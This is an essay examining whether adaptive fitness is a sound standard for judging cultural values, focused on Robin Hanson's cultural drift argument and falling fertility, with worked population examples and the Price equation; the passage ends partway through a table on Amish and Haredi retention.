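# Whether adaptive fitness is a sound standard for judging cultural values

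## What it means to judge values by fitness

A cultural value is a shared view of what is good, right or worth pursuing that people learn from one another and that can change between generations. People mostly judge such values by moral standards, such as whether they make lives better or lead people to treat others fairly. Some writers instead use a standard drawn from evolutionary theory. They ask whether a value helps or hinders those who hold it in the competition to persist and multiply, and they count it against the value if it hinders them. The general form of this fitness standard is that a value is worse to the extent that it lowers fitness.

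Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has made the most sustained recent case of this kind. He thinks the shared values of the modern world have been going wrong for a century or more, and that falling birth rates are the clearest sign.

### Selection, adaptation and learning from others

Selection is change in a population that happens because some variants leave more copies than others. It occurs when members differ in ways that affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in those respects. Fitness is the expected success of something at reproducing or being copied, compared with its rivals in a given environment. A trait is adaptive if it raises fitness and maladaptive if it lowers it. These terms don't express approval or disapproval. A mutation that lets a malaria parasite survive a drug is adaptive for the parasite, but nobody thinks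 better of the mutation for that reason. Whether a trait is adaptive or maladaptive also depends on whose fitness is being considered, in which environment and over what period, since a value might help a group grow while leaving its individual members with fewer descendants.

Darwin's theory does not require genes, because it works no matter what makes offspring resemble their parents, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* points out. Children who learn a skill at home, for example, resemble their parents in that skill. But people also learn from friends, teachers and famous people. This changes the theory a good deal, because a habit can then spread even if the people who adopt it leave fewer descendants.

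The standard illustration is the fall in Italian birth rates in the nineteenth century, when the average number of children per woman fell from about five to two. Suppose that half the women in a population have five children and half have two, that all the children survive, and that every daughter copies her mother. Women from large families then make up 71 percent of the next generation of women and 86 percent of the one after, so small families could not have become the norm that way. The geneticists Luigi Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman argued in 1981 that women must have picked up the preference for fewer children from their peers and from other women of their mothers' generation. In their model, women also had to be disposed to adopt that preference while it was still rare. If they had adopted whatever family size was most common around them, large families would have remained the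 norm.

The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson argue that evolution produced creatures that learn from non-parents because such learning is adaptive on average, even though it can pass on some habits that are not. Seeing who is successful is much easier than working out which of many habits bring success, so copying prestigious people is a decent rule of thumb. So is doing what the locals do, particularly for someone who has just arrived and does not know which plants are poisonous.

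### Hanson's cultural drift argument

Hanson starts from the premise that humans owe their success more to this sort of copying than to individual cleverness. In his post *Our Big Oops*, which summarizes his whole argument, he calls cultural evolution humanity's superpower and concludes that modern societies have broken it.

In *I Fear Maladaptive Culture*, Hanson worries about shared norms, where results take a long time to show, a fair trial needs a large group, and people punish anyone who tries something different. He does not worry about practices that individuals can easily test for themselves. Someone who wants to catch more fish, for example, can copy whoever brings home the most and drop the method if it fails. He also grants that technology and business practice are improving at record rates. But if the members of a culture cannot easily differ on a norm, selection can act on it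 only between cultures, when one with bad norms shrinks or disappears and another takes its place.

Hanson's model for this is business firms. In a podcast interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he argued that company cultures tend to decay even though managers have money at stake and can fire almost anyone, and that industries improve mostly because good firms replace bad ones. The analogy makes the mechanism plausible, but it is weaker as evidence about whole civilisations, which Hanson concedes are harder to understand and have less data available.

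Whether selection keeps a set of cultures adaptive then depends on four quantities: how many separate cultures there are, how badly failure harms them, how fast their surroundings change, and how fast they change from within. In *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, a conversation with Ivan, Hanson compared the world of 1700 with the present on all four.

In Hanson's account, most people in 1700 lived in one of several hundred thousand peasant cultures, each with about a thousand people around a village. Nation-building merged these into one or two hundred national cultures, often by force. Over the last century, the elites of those nations have come to share a single outlook on the things that matter most for selection, such as marriage, work and family, though they still differ in food and holidays. His interviewer objected that religious and conservative people still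 have more children than others, so some relevant variety remains. Hanson accepted this but thought that two cultures, or even ten, were very few compared with hundreds of thousands.

Selection has weakened too. Peasant communities lived near subsistence, so one that adopted a harmful custom could easily succumb to famine, disease or war, and its neighbours would absorb what was left. Rich, healthy and peaceful cultures seldom die. Selection among them now works mainly through differences in birth rates, which take centuries to have much effect.

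The world economy once took about a thousand years to double and now takes under twenty. Hanson uses the doubling time as a rough measure of how quickly people's circumstances change, and so of how quickly norms have to adjust. Norms used to change imperceptibly because each generation tried to live as the last one had. From about 1900, he says, artists and intellectuals began to seek cultural change for its own sake, and high schools and colleges brought together enough young people to form their own movements. He thinks such activists have won most of their fights, and that they chose their causes for reasons that have little to do with what would help a society last.

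Because of these changes, Hanson expects cultural drift, his name for cultural change that selection no longer keeps adaptive. The term is broader than "drift" in biology, which means random change. It also covers predictable changes, such as a move back towards the habits of foragers, with more leisure and travel and less religion, war and self-control. He excludes change that selection produced and change that follows an older programme that selection once favoured, as when people behave differently in crowded conditions. Deliberate reasoning could in principle keep culture adaptive in place of selection, but he doubts that it does, because people so often use reason to justify norms they already hold.

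If all of this is right, there is reason not to expect new norms to be adaptive, but that doesn't show that any particular norm is maladaptive. Hanson said on The Jim Rutt Show that he has little confidence either way about any one change, and that his guess that the effect is bad is about a thousand of them accumulating. The general argument is therefore of little help in judging a single value, such as the modern regard for higher education, without evidence about that value.

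Hanson thinks falling fertility provides such evidence. He became interested in the subject when he noticed that half a dozen cultural trends were all reducing births at once, and he wanted to know why they all had the same effect. In *Humanity's Sports Car Has Broken Steering*, he calls falling fertility the strongest sign that culture is off course and attributes it mainly to changing norms about school, work, marriage, housing, gender roles and raising children.

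Fertility has clearly fallen. Humanity is now probably below replacement fertility, the level at which each generation just replaces itself, according to IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026), and neither war nor plague had ever caused that. Why fertility fell is less certain. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde (2026), in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, finds the decline concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and attributes it to modernity, which makes childlessness cheap and a third child more expensive. This explanation seems to be at least partly about costs, and if costs explain most of the decline, low fertility is weaker evidence of drifting norms than Hanson supposes. Hanson's other suspected symptoms, including mental illness, drug addiction and overgrown legal codes, are even more speculative,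 and he presents them more tentatively.

He expects the world's population and economy to peak and then shrink, and innovation to gradually stop. Small, insular and very fertile religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly observant Jews) would eventually come to dominate the world. The Amish number about 400,000 and have been doubling roughly every twenty years. At that rate, they would reach eight billion in a little under three centuries.

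### From "less fit" to "worse"

Suppose a society comes to prize long schooling and late parenthood. Young people stay in education through their twenties and have children later, and fertility falls from 3 children per woman to 1.5. Where few children die, a population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself. With no migration, 1,000 people at the new rate would have about 360 successors three generations later, compared with about 2,900 at the old rate. This eightfold difference slightly understates the gap, because later births also lengthen the generations.

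Demographers and historians can investigate the factual claim that prizing long schooling and late parenthood lowers this society's fitness. Even if that claim is true, the further judgment that the new value is worse than the old one can be false. People in this society may live longer, know more and be glad of the choice they have, and those benefits may or may not be worth a smaller population. The fertility figures alone cannot settle that question, so someone can accept them all and still prefer the new value without contradiction.

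The verdict therefore follows from the factual claim only with a further claim that connects them, a bridge premise. The simplest would be that whatever lowers fitness is worse to that extent, but this only restates the fitness standard without giving a reason to believe it.

It is easy to miss that Hanson needs a premise linking fitness to value, because so many of his words already imply a judgment. He calls culture "broken" or says it has gone "off the rails". His favourite image is a car drifting off a road, but everyone agrees that a car should stay on the road because the driver wants to arrive somewhere. The dispute is over whether a culture has any comparable destination and, if so, whether that destination is to leave as many successors as possible.

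A forum post, *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, asks from whose perspective drift is a problem. It argues that if the Amish replace modern liberal societies, selection among cultures is working as it should. The losses Hanson emphasizes, less innovation and less liberty, are losses by the standards of the culture that is dying out. Hanson largely agreed in the comments. He wrote that people value things about their culture that its replacement would destroy, and that the evolutionary view is meant to show them that threat.

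This is a reasonable answer, but it changes the argument. Fitness now matters as a means of keeping other things people care about, so its importance depends on how much they care about those things and how well fitness protects them. Hanson's own preferences match this reading better than they match the fitness standard. He values open inquiry more than anything else in modern culture, and he regrets that the Amish and Haredim do not share it, although by his own account their cultures are fitter. His interviewer's follow-up essay, *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, points out that Hanson wants to save cherished parts of a maladapted culture from selection, even though attachment to such things in defiance of selection seems to be part of what made the culture maladapted.

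So it matters a great deal which bridge a given writer is using. There are four serious candidates:

1. **"Good" means "fit".** To call the new regard for schooling worse just is to say that it leaves fewer successors.
2. **Values have a function they can fail at.** Norms about family exist to keep a society going, much as hearts exist to pump blood, and a norm that halves the birth rate is defective in the way that a failing heart is.
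3. **Only what survives can achieve anything.** Whatever the society hopes to do in the long run, it needs successors to do it, since, as Hanson puts it, "maladaptive lineages go away".
4. **Survival is evidence of hidden benefit.** The older custom of early parenthood outlasted many rivals, so it probably did some good that nobody has noticed, and those who discard it take a risk.

These claims differ, and an argument for one may not support the others. The third, for example, leaves people free to choose what they want to achieve. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), Hanson grants that people may not much care about winning the evolutionary game, but he warns that tendencies like theirs will then make up a shrinking share of future behaviour. Under the fourth, fitness is a clue to something else of value, but it can mislead. A custom may have lasted because it served the powerful, or because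 people punished anyone who gave it up.

Assessing any claim of this kind in the order below saves work, because if the value does not lower fitness, no bridge premise is needed.

| Step | Question to ask | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the bearer and the period | Whose fitness, and over how long? | The parents' descendants, the number of people who prize schooling, or the society's strength against its neighbours? |
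| 2. Check the fact | Does the value itself lower that fitness? | Did the regard for schooling cause the fall from 3 to 1.5, or did costs and contraception? |
| 3. Find the bridge premise | What is supposed to make "less fit" count as "worse"? | Which of the four does the critic rely on? |
| 4. Test the premise | Is it true, and does it cover this case? | If early parenthood once had a hidden benefit, does it still have one? |
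| 5. Apply other standards | What else does the value bring about, good or bad? | What happens to welfare, freedom, knowledge and the care of the old? |
| 6. Reach a verdict | How much does the loss of fitness count, given all that? | Is 1.5 children per woman a serious fault, a cost worth paying, or neither? |

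## Say whose fitness is meant, and over what period

A reader of Hanson's blog once asked whether he ultimately meant to judge cultures by a biological criterion such as population size. The question matters because the claim that a value is maladaptive is neither true nor false until the speaker specifies whose fitness counts (the bearer), who the rivals are, what environment they compete in, and how long the competition lasts. Changing any of these can reverse the verdict, even if the facts about the value stay the same.

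### The bearer

Biologists have never agreed on what kind of thing has fitness. In *Cultural selection*, Lewens (2024), a philosopher of science at Cambridge, lists organisms, genes, groups and even species as candidates. Fitness may also mean the number of immediate offspring, the expected number of descendants many generations later, or just the ability to persist. Lewens sees no harm in this variety as long as writers say which sense they mean.

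Biological evolution passes on genes more faithfully than anything else, and a count of gene copies includes the effect of helping relatives, which a count of children misses. A woman might be so devoted to her wider family that she has no children and helps her sisters raise theirs. A child would carry half her genes, and a niece or nephew carries about a quarter. If she gives up two children and four extra nieces and nephews survive because of her, she breaks even in gene copies. If five survive, her devotion is adaptive for her genes, even though she has no descendants.

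Counting a person's descendants is cruder than counting copies of their genes, but much easier because governments register births. Both counts measure reproductive fitness, and critics of low fertility usually have one of them in mind.

When a value works only if many people share it, it is natural to judge it by group fitness, meaning how well a group persists, grows or displaces other groups. Darwin thought that a tribe whose members were courageous, obedient and ready to sacrifice themselves for the common good would defeat most other tribes, though courage is disastrous for the individual fitness of the young men who die in the fighting. Group fitness also suits Hanson's argument, since he worries about norms that only whole cultures can test. But low fertility doesn't always reduce group fitness. A society that educates its young people until they are 25 may have fewer of them and still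 outproduce and outfight its neighbours for a long time.

Fitness can also belong to the value itself. A value's cultural fitness is the number of people who come to hold it, however they learn it. This is the obvious measure for explaining why values spread, and it often differs from how many descendants the value's holders leave. Lewens imagines an appealing form of religious celibacy that wins converts quickly but leaves them all childless. He also imagines a skill in preparing medicines that keeps people alive and helps its holders reproduce, but spreads poorly because it is so hard to learn that only the experts' own children have time to master it.

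### Rivals, environment and period

Fitness is relative, so a birth rate means little by itself. If the holders of a value have 1.5 children per couple, births raise their share of the population where everyone else has 1.2 and lower it where everyone else has 2.5. A critic who compares secular city-dwellers with the Amish may therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one who compares them with secular city-dwellers in a neighboring country. Close rivals are easier to observe and compete more directly, but distant ones may matter more in the long run.

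The environment matters just as much. On an open frontier, a custom of dividing the farm among all the sons gives each of them enough land to raise a family. Where no free land remains, the same custom leaves plots too small to live on. People may keep it anyway. *The Cultural Evolution of Human Nature* describes how a norm that once helped a group compete can persist after conditions change, because people still punish those who break it. The old environment may be the right one for explaining where a norm came from, but a critic who wants people to change their values today needs to use the present one. Hanson accepts a similar limit in *On Evolved Values*, where he writes that selection shapes creatures to behave as if they wanted many descendants, but that this need only hold in the environment where they were selected.

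Comparisons of fitness depend on whether growth is counted by generations or by years. Suppose two groups both grow by a quarter each generation, but parents have their children at 25 on average in the first group and at 35 in the second. The groups are equally fit per generation, but after a century the first is about 2.4 times its original size and the second about 1.9 times. The length of the period matters even more. A farming method that doubles the harvest but ruins the soil in eighty years is adaptive over fifty years and maladaptive over two hundred.

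Long periods seem to fit the idea of fitness better, since the point is to find out what lasts. But nobody can hold the rivals and the environment fixed for that long. The projection of Amish dominance assumes that the Amish population keeps doubling for centuries, and one commenter on Hanson's blog doubted that the trend would hold for more than a few decades.

### Whether cultural fitness makes sense

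Reproductive fitness is easier to define than cultural fitness, because every birth has a date and two parents. Several theorists think cultural fitness is an incoherent idea. If they are right, nobody can defend a low-fertility value by calling it culturally fit, because the phrase is meaningless. In *Is cultural fitness hopelessly confused?*, the philosophers Ramsey and De Block (2015) defend the concept against four charges. They argue that each charge fails to undermine cultural fitness, and that any remaining difficulty is one biologists already tolerate in their own field.

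The psychologist Liane Gabora objects that fitness is a count of offspring in the next generation, and that culture has no generations, because a seemingly dead idea can come back into use. Ramsey and De Block reply that fitness can be measured without generations, by comparing how common a variant is now with how common it is after a stated interval. Biologists already do this for species that breed several times or at very different ages.

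Deciding what to count is harder. Ramsey and De Block imagine a T-shirt design that exists in its designer's head, in her sketches and computer files, in a warehouse of unsold stock, and in the wardrobes of customers who have bought twenty each. Theorists who treat ideas as self-copying "memes" would count every copy. Ramsey and De Block think this confuses growth with reproduction. A botanist comparing the success of white and purple foxgloves should count the plants, not the flowers. They propose counting each person once for each variant, however many copies that person owns. This seems clearly right for values, since someone who posts a hundred times about the importance of education is still one person who values it.

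The remaining two charges come from Strimling, Enquist and Eriksson, who argued in 2009 that repeated learning makes culture unlike genetic inheritance. People meet the same idea many times and can drop it after adopting it. Its success therefore depends on how readily they adopt it and how firmly they keep it. Catchy but forgettable ideas do best when people have few chances to learn, but as those chances increase, the advantage shifts to ideas that are harder to pick up and harder to drop. So no single number can predict how common an idea will become. Ramsey and De Block accept this and include both properties in fitness. A claim about fitness then also has to specify how many chances to learn the environment offers.

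Strimling and his colleagues also showed that variant A can tie with both B and C, although C beats B. This looks like a contradiction, because two things equal to a third should be equal to each other. Ramsey and De Block respond with the example of male side-blotched lizards, which have orange, blue or yellow throats, each colour with its own mating strategy. Orange beats blue, blue beats yellow, and yellow beats orange. Biologists still consider fitness meaningful, but they conclude that a ranking holds only for a particular set of rivals, and the same should go for ideas.

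I find these replies convincing

 as far as they go. Each one rescues cultural fitness by tying it to a stated interval, environment or set of rivals, which is what any claim about fitness needs anyway.

### One change, counted two ways

The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970, shows how a value can be unfit for its holders' genes and fit as a piece of culture. It splits the change in a population into a part that comes from differences in fitness and a part that comes from offspring differing from their parents:

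Δz̄ = Cov(w,z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

- **z** is a person's score on the trait. Here it is 1 for someone who holds the value and 0 for someone who does not, so the average, z̄, is the share of holders, and Δz̄ is the change in that share over one generation.
- **w** is fitness, the number of offspring, and w̄ is its average.
- **Cov(w,z)** is the covariance of fitness and the trait. It is positive if holders have more offspring than other people and negative if they have fewer. This is the selection term.
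- **E(wΔz)** is the average difference between parents and their offspring, with each parent weighted by number of offspring. This is the transmission term.

Half the people in a hypothetical population of 1,000 hold a value. For simplicity, holders marry only holders, and all children survive. Couples who hold the value have 1.5 children and other couples have 2.5, so w̄ is 2. The covariance is the average of w times z, minus the product of the two averages, which is 0.75 − (2 × 0.5) = −0.25. Dividing by w̄ gives −0.125. If all children take after their parents, the transmission term is zero, and the share of holders falls from 50 to 37.5 percent.

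Now suppose that 40 percent of the other couples' children adopt the value. Holders' children still match their parents, so they add nothing to the transmission term. The others' children differ from their parents by 0.4 on average, so the transmission term is (0.5 × 2.5 × 0.4) / 2 = +0.25. The total change is −0.125 + 0.25 = +0.125, and the share of holders rises to 62.5 percent, even though they had far fewer children.

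In *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, Nettle (2020) simulated similar opposing pressures among 1,000 singers over twenty generations. Singers of complicated songs attracted more pupils, so selection favoured complexity. But the pupils forgot the difficult passages and replaced them with something more obvious, so songs became steadily simpler. Two other simulations produced almost the same curve, one in which simple songs attracted more pupils and one in which pupils chose their teachers at random and simplified what they heard. The direction of a trend is therefore not enough to tell us what selection favours.

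The equation also works if w counts cultural offspring. Suppose that every child who adopted the value learned it from a holder. The 250 couples who hold it then have 625 cultural offspring, or 2.5 per couple, and the other 250 couples have 375, or 1.5 per couple, so the two fitness figures have swapped. The transmission term is now zero, because everyone matches their cultural parents, and the selection term is +0.125. The share still rises to 62.5 percent, but selection now accounts for the whole increase.

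This second count depends on knowing who learned from whom, and the more recent doubts about cultural fitness concern this point. Nettle's *What is cultural evolution like?* gives the example of two scientists who keep revising each other's ideas until neither is clearly the ancestor. Lewens describes a keyboard shortcut that spreads with computers because everyone works it out alone. Young people might likewise come to value schooling because employers demand diplomas, without learning that value from anyone who already held it.

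In *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour*, El Mouden, André, Nettle and colleagues built a version of the Price equation for culture in which fitness measures influence on other people's traits. Lewens objects that influence already involves resemblance, whereas the equation needs to keep the number of offspring separate from how closely they resemble their parents. If someone's behaviour shocks onlookers into doing the opposite, it is unclear whether that person has many cultural offspring or none.

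These doubts matter a lot for a general science of culture but less for judging a single value. We can count how many people hold a value at two dates without identifying their cultural parents. The count can show that the value has spread, but not why it spread or whether its holders were responsible.

### Hanson's "purple" example

In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson argues that people can succeed in spreading a value without winning the evolutionary game. He imagines someone whose actions are making the colour purple more common. The habit of promoting purple belongs to a package that also includes the person's genes, other habits and community. If purple does not help the rest of the package reproduce, and the rest is losing to its rivals, then the people who promote purple will dwindle, and purple will stop spreading and probably decline.

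If we run the worked example forward with the same birth rates and the same 40 percent adoption, we can see the strength and limits of this argument.

| Generation | Population | Holders | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 625 | 62.5% |
| 2 | 938 | 656 | 70% |
| 3 | 844 | 633 | 75% |
| 4 | 738 | 580 | 79% |

The share of holders keeps rising, but their number peaks in the second generation and then falls. The number of non-holders also falls, even though they have 2.5 children per couple, because two in five of those children adopt the value. If adoption stopped after generation 4, non-holders would outnumber holders again within three generations.

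Adoption of the value might well slow down, because families differ in how many of their children they lose to conversion. A family line with 2.5 children per couple that lost only a tenth of them would grow by an eighth each generation while everyone around it shrank. Eventually most people without the value would come from families like that, and few of them would convert. This is the best case for Hanson's argument, and it depends on what share of their children such groups actually keep.

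*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* discusses a model by Kolk and colleagues with a similar implication. When children reliably inherit their parents' preferences about family size, high fertility eventually takes over. Low fertility can last only if new lifestyles that favour small families keep appearing at a high rate. Hanson's conclusion therefore holds if low-fertility cultures run out of converts, but it can fail as long as people keep inventing attractive ways to live with few children.

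Some values have also lasted without help from their holders' descendants. Celibate monastic orders, for example, have survived for well over a thousand years by recruiting other people's children. Hanson allows whole communities to be units of selection, so he could reply that the monks belong to a community that includes the fertile families around them. But then celibacy may be adaptive for that community, and the monks' low fertility is no evidence against it. The purple example is a good reason not to treat a value's present growth as proof of its long-run success, but it does not show that only descendants should count.

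### Where arguments slip

A common mistake is to change whose fitness is meant partway through an argument. Someone might reason that people who prize long schooling have fewer children, so the regard for schooling is maladaptive and will die out, and so societies that hold it will lose to societies that don't. This argument moves from people's descendants to the value itself, and then to societies. Predicting that the value will die out requires evidence about how many converts it gains, and predicting that those societies will lose requires evidence about their relative strength. Defenders of modern values make the same mistake in reverse when they argue that values which have spread across the world can't be reducing the number of descendants their holders have.

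In Nothing Human's *Robin Hanson on cultural evolution*, Hanson describes culture as literally Darwinian, a set of things that inherit from other things and vary in fitness. The fitness in that description belongs to cultural things, but his main evidence, falling fertility, is about how many descendants people have. He connects the two with the purple argument, so his case is only as strong as the assumption that converts will run out.

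The other mistake is to define fitness by the result. If "fit" just means "survived", then "the fit survive" is a tautology. The biologist David Sloan Wilson, whom Ramsey and De Block cite, made this point by noting that calling the opening notes of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony a powerful meme because they are common does not explain why they are common. The Price equation does not solve the problem, because it uses the number of offspring people actually had. As Nettle explains, the equation is true by arithmetic and predicts nothing about the next generation.

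The remedy is to treat fitness as expected success and to estimate it from something other than the outcome. Given the birth and adoption rates in the worked example, a forecaster would predict that 70 percent of people will hold the value by the second generation. This prediction can be tested, because it is wrong if the figure turns out to be 55 percent.

Modern culture has displaced almost all of its rivals, so judged by past success alone, it would be about the fittest on record. Hanson calls it maladaptive because he expects it to lose from now on. His claim is a forecast, not a circular argument, and anyone who makes it should say which rivals will win, what will count as winning, and by when.

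## Check that the value does lower fitness

Hanson's forecast depends mainly on births. A critic who says that a modern value lowers reproductive fitness is claiming that the value leads people to have smaller families and that smaller families leave fewer descendants in the end. There are good data on the second claim, but it is much harder to show that a value, rather than the price of housing, made the families small.

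### How far fertility has fallen

In 1950 no country had a fertility rate below 2.1 children per woman. By 2023, 130 of the 237 countries and areas in the United Nations' figures did, according to an atlas by IFFS, the international federation of fertility societies. About 68 percent of the world's people live in such countries (Space Daily, *More than two-thirds of the world's people now live in countries having*, 2026, citing a related UN publication). Annual births worldwide peaked at 146 million in 2012 and had fallen to 132 million by 2023. The United States' fertility rate is at a record low of 1.6 (Chamie, *Historic Low Fertility Rate in the United States*, 2026).

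More recent estimates are lower. Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick put the world fertility rate for 2026 at about 2.2 or less, which is close to replacement once you account for child deaths in poorer countries. They found fertility still trending downwards in 219 countries and territories and clearly levelling off in none, according to a Chinese news report, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平* (2026). In their model the world's population peaks at 9 billion in 2056, while the UN's 2024 projection has it peaking at 10.3 billion in 2084.

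These rates count births in a single period, so they are an imperfect guide to fitness. When women postpone having children, the yearly rate drops even if each of them ends up with as many as her mother had. If the average age at birth rises by a tenth of a year every year, a population whose women eventually have 2.0 children on average will show a rate of about 1.8. But postponement is unlikely to explain most of the current decline, because it has lasted so long and spread so widely. The St. Louis Fed's *Declining Fertility Rates across the World* (2026) reports that rates have fallen for several decades in both high-income and low-income countries.

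### Whether small families catch up later

Having fewer children could still be adaptive if parents gave each child more and those children went on to have larger families. Something like this may have happened in the past. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* used church registers to follow three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. It reports a trade-off between how many children people had and how well those children survived and reproduced.

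*Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) tested the idea in a modern society. The study followed 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, and all their registered descendants up to 2009. The data included how many children these people's parents had and what work the head of the household did. For the later generations, the data included school marks, university entry, income, survival, marriage and number of children.

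To measure long-term fitness, they estimated how many more children each living descendant could expect to have, given that person's age, sex and existing children. They multiplied this by the share of genes the descendant had inherited from the original cohort member, and added up the results. For example, a granddaughter who could expect one more child added 0.25 to the total.

Children from small families did end up with more money and status. Those from families of one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than those from families of seven or more, and they were much more likely to go to university. Some of this advantage lasted to the parents' great-grandchildren. The benefit was largest in families already well off.

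Cohort members' long-term fitness rose almost linearly with the number of children they had (a correlation of 0.84) and did not level off even for the largest families. They averaged 1.7 children, far below the number that would have maximised their fitness.

This is strong evidence, although it comes from one part of one country with a generous welfare state. The parents also chose their family sizes, so the comparison is not an experiment. Wealth might protect a lineage in a famine or a war, and Sweden had neither during these years. Anyone arguing that small families are adaptive for the parents' genes would now have to rely on a benefit of that kind, or on one that takes more than four generations to appear.

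### Why people adopt small families

Demographers call the move from high death and birth rates to low ones the demographic transition. It is awkward for evolutionary theory because people began having fewer children just when they could afford more. The sociobiologist Daniel Vining called it the "central theoretical problem of human sociobiology" in 1986. *A Theory of Culture for Evolutionary Demography* (Colleran, 2024) describes the many attempts since then to solve it.

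The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan traces small families to an evolved desire for wealth and status, which used to bring more surviving children. In his account, modern labour markets reward skill so heavily that parents can keep investing in a child almost without limit, even though nearly all children now survive without that investment. The Swedish results fit this account well. In its table of evolutionary explanations, *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* classes Kaplan's as one in which low fertility is not adaptive. It classes the same way the simpler idea that contraception separated sex from reproduction before human psychology could adjust.

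Boyd and Richerson, who give culture a larger role, explain in *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness* why selection has not made people better at avoiding harmful habits when they copy others. An Inuit hunter can try one or two changes to a kayak, but he can't work out the best design alone. The right balance between work and family is even harder to find by trial, since the results take a lifetime to appear. People therefore have to take most of what they know on trust, and people who reliably rejected every maladaptive idea would also have to give up most of the benefits of culture.

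In *Not by Genes Alone* (2005), Boyd and Richerson apply this to family size. Teachers, managers and other influential people tend to have spent a long time in education and put off having children. Young people look up to them and copy their way of life, including the small family, and a teacher with one child may influence a thousand pupils in this way.

This mechanism can explain how small families spread to people who had no financial reason to want them. But it is hard to confirm, because couples responding separately to the same wages and costs would produce the same pattern. In Kaplan's account, the desire for status is ancient and only the surroundings are new, whereas in Boyd and Richerson's, people have adopted a new ideal of family life.

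### What the genetic studies add

Geneticists have studied which inherited traits are now associated with having more children. They often use a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait such as years of education. In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017) calculated a score for education for 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975. Women with a score one standard deviation higher had 0.084 fewer children on average, and men had 0.054 fewer. They estimate that the average score has been falling by about 0.010 standard deviations a decade.

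Timing accounted for most of the difference. Women with higher scores started their families later, and the correlation disappears if children born to mothers aged 21 or younger are left out. Among women whose education was on record, adjusting for years of schooling only reduced the gap from 0.097 children to 0.071. Kong and colleagues suspect that the score partly reflects a tendency to plan ahead and wait for rewards.

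Other countries show a similar pattern. *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* (Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui, 2022) examined 33 scores in 409,629 Britons and found that those predicting higher earnings, more education and better health also predicted fewer children. Among people who became parents late, these scores predicted more children. *Natural Selection Across Three Generations of Americans* (Hugh-Jones and Edwards, 2024) compared 68 scores in 8,827 white Americans. The more strongly a score predicted education, the more strongly it predicted having few children (a correlation of −0.83). The correlations for the generations before and after were weaker but in the same direction.

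Studies of actual schooling and ability have less uniform results. Meitern and Hõrak (2025), in *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia*, found that women with only primary education had about 0.4 more children than women with degrees. Among men born since the 1950s, however, graduates generally had the most children, though their lead may be overestimated because the register probably misses some children of poorly educated fathers. *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* compared brothers, which removes many differences in upbringing. Those in the lowest ability group had 0.58 fewer children than men with an IQ of 100, and those in the highest had 0.14 more. The claim that education or intelligence lowers fitness is therefore wrong for at least some groups of men.

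None of these studies measured anyone's values, so they bear on cultural criticism only indirectly. Their most useful finding may be that genetic selection is slow. Kong and colleagues extrapolate from their results that selection could be lowering IQ by 0.30 points a decade. Measured IQ rose by about 3 points a decade in the mid-twentieth century, ten times as fast and in the other direction. Hugh-Jones and Edwards likewise conclude that changes in the environment have affected these traits much more than selection has. Genetic selection might eventually reverse a cultural trend, but it won't within a few decades.

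### Whether low-fertility societies lose

Some of the richest societies have the lowest fertility. In Singapore, the rate fell from 0.97 children per woman in 2024 to 0.87 in 2025, according to a Russian news report, АПН's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения* (2026). This shows that a society can reach very low fertility without first becoming poor or weak. It doesn't show that low fertility made Singapore rich, since wealth may have lowered fertility.

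The penalty is slow to arrive, probably because rising output per worker can make up for a shrinking workforce. A workforce that shrinks by a quarter over thirty years loses just under 1 percent a year, so output per worker only has to grow by about 1 percent a year to keep total output steady. The country may still lose power relative to a rival whose output doubles in that time, and productivity may not keep growing in a world with fewer people.

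Low-fertility societies also attract migrants. Chamie points to the growing importance of immigration for the United States as its birth rate falls. A commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, argued that immigration can keep most low-fertility countries growing because most of them are rich, while the countries the migrants leave lose people. Selection between countries might then never work against the low-fertility culture. I would give this argument limited weight, because it depends on other countries continuing to have enough people to supply migrants, and fertility is falling in nearly all of them.

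Imitation has helped low-fertility societies even more than migration has. Other countries have adopted much of the schooling, city life and salaried work that go with the small family, whether or not they copied the small family itself. This is a success for the culture, and it also protects the societies that started it, since a falling birth rate does less harm to a country's relative position when its rivals' birth rates are falling too. On present evidence, low fertility has not yet harmed these societies much in competition with each other. The rivals most likely to gain from it are the small groups inside them that have kept large families.

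### The Amish, the Haredim and retention

The Amish population is now doubling about every twenty years, a growth rate of 3.5 percent a year. Their retention rate, the share of children raised in the community who stay as adults, is usually estimated at around 85 percent or more. Israel's Haredi population has been growing by about 4 percent a year, and Haredi women have more than six children on average. Most Haredi children also stay, though the share depends on how researchers distinguish Haredi from other Orthodox Jews.

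An invented example shows how much a group's growth can depend on retention, the share of its children who stay. An insular group of 10,000 people has 6 children per woman. An open society of 1,000,000 has 1.5 and absorbs everyone who leaves the insular group. All children survive, half are girls, and those who leave adopt the open society's family size. With retention *r*, each generation of the insular group is 3*r* times as large as the last. Each generation of the open society is 0.75 times as large as the last, plus 3(1 − *r*) people for each member of the insular group's previous generation.

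| Generation | Insular group, 85% stay | Open society | Insular group, 20% stay | Open society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 25,500 | 754,500 | 6,000 | 774,000 |
| 2 | 65,025 | 577,350 | 3,600 | 594,900 |
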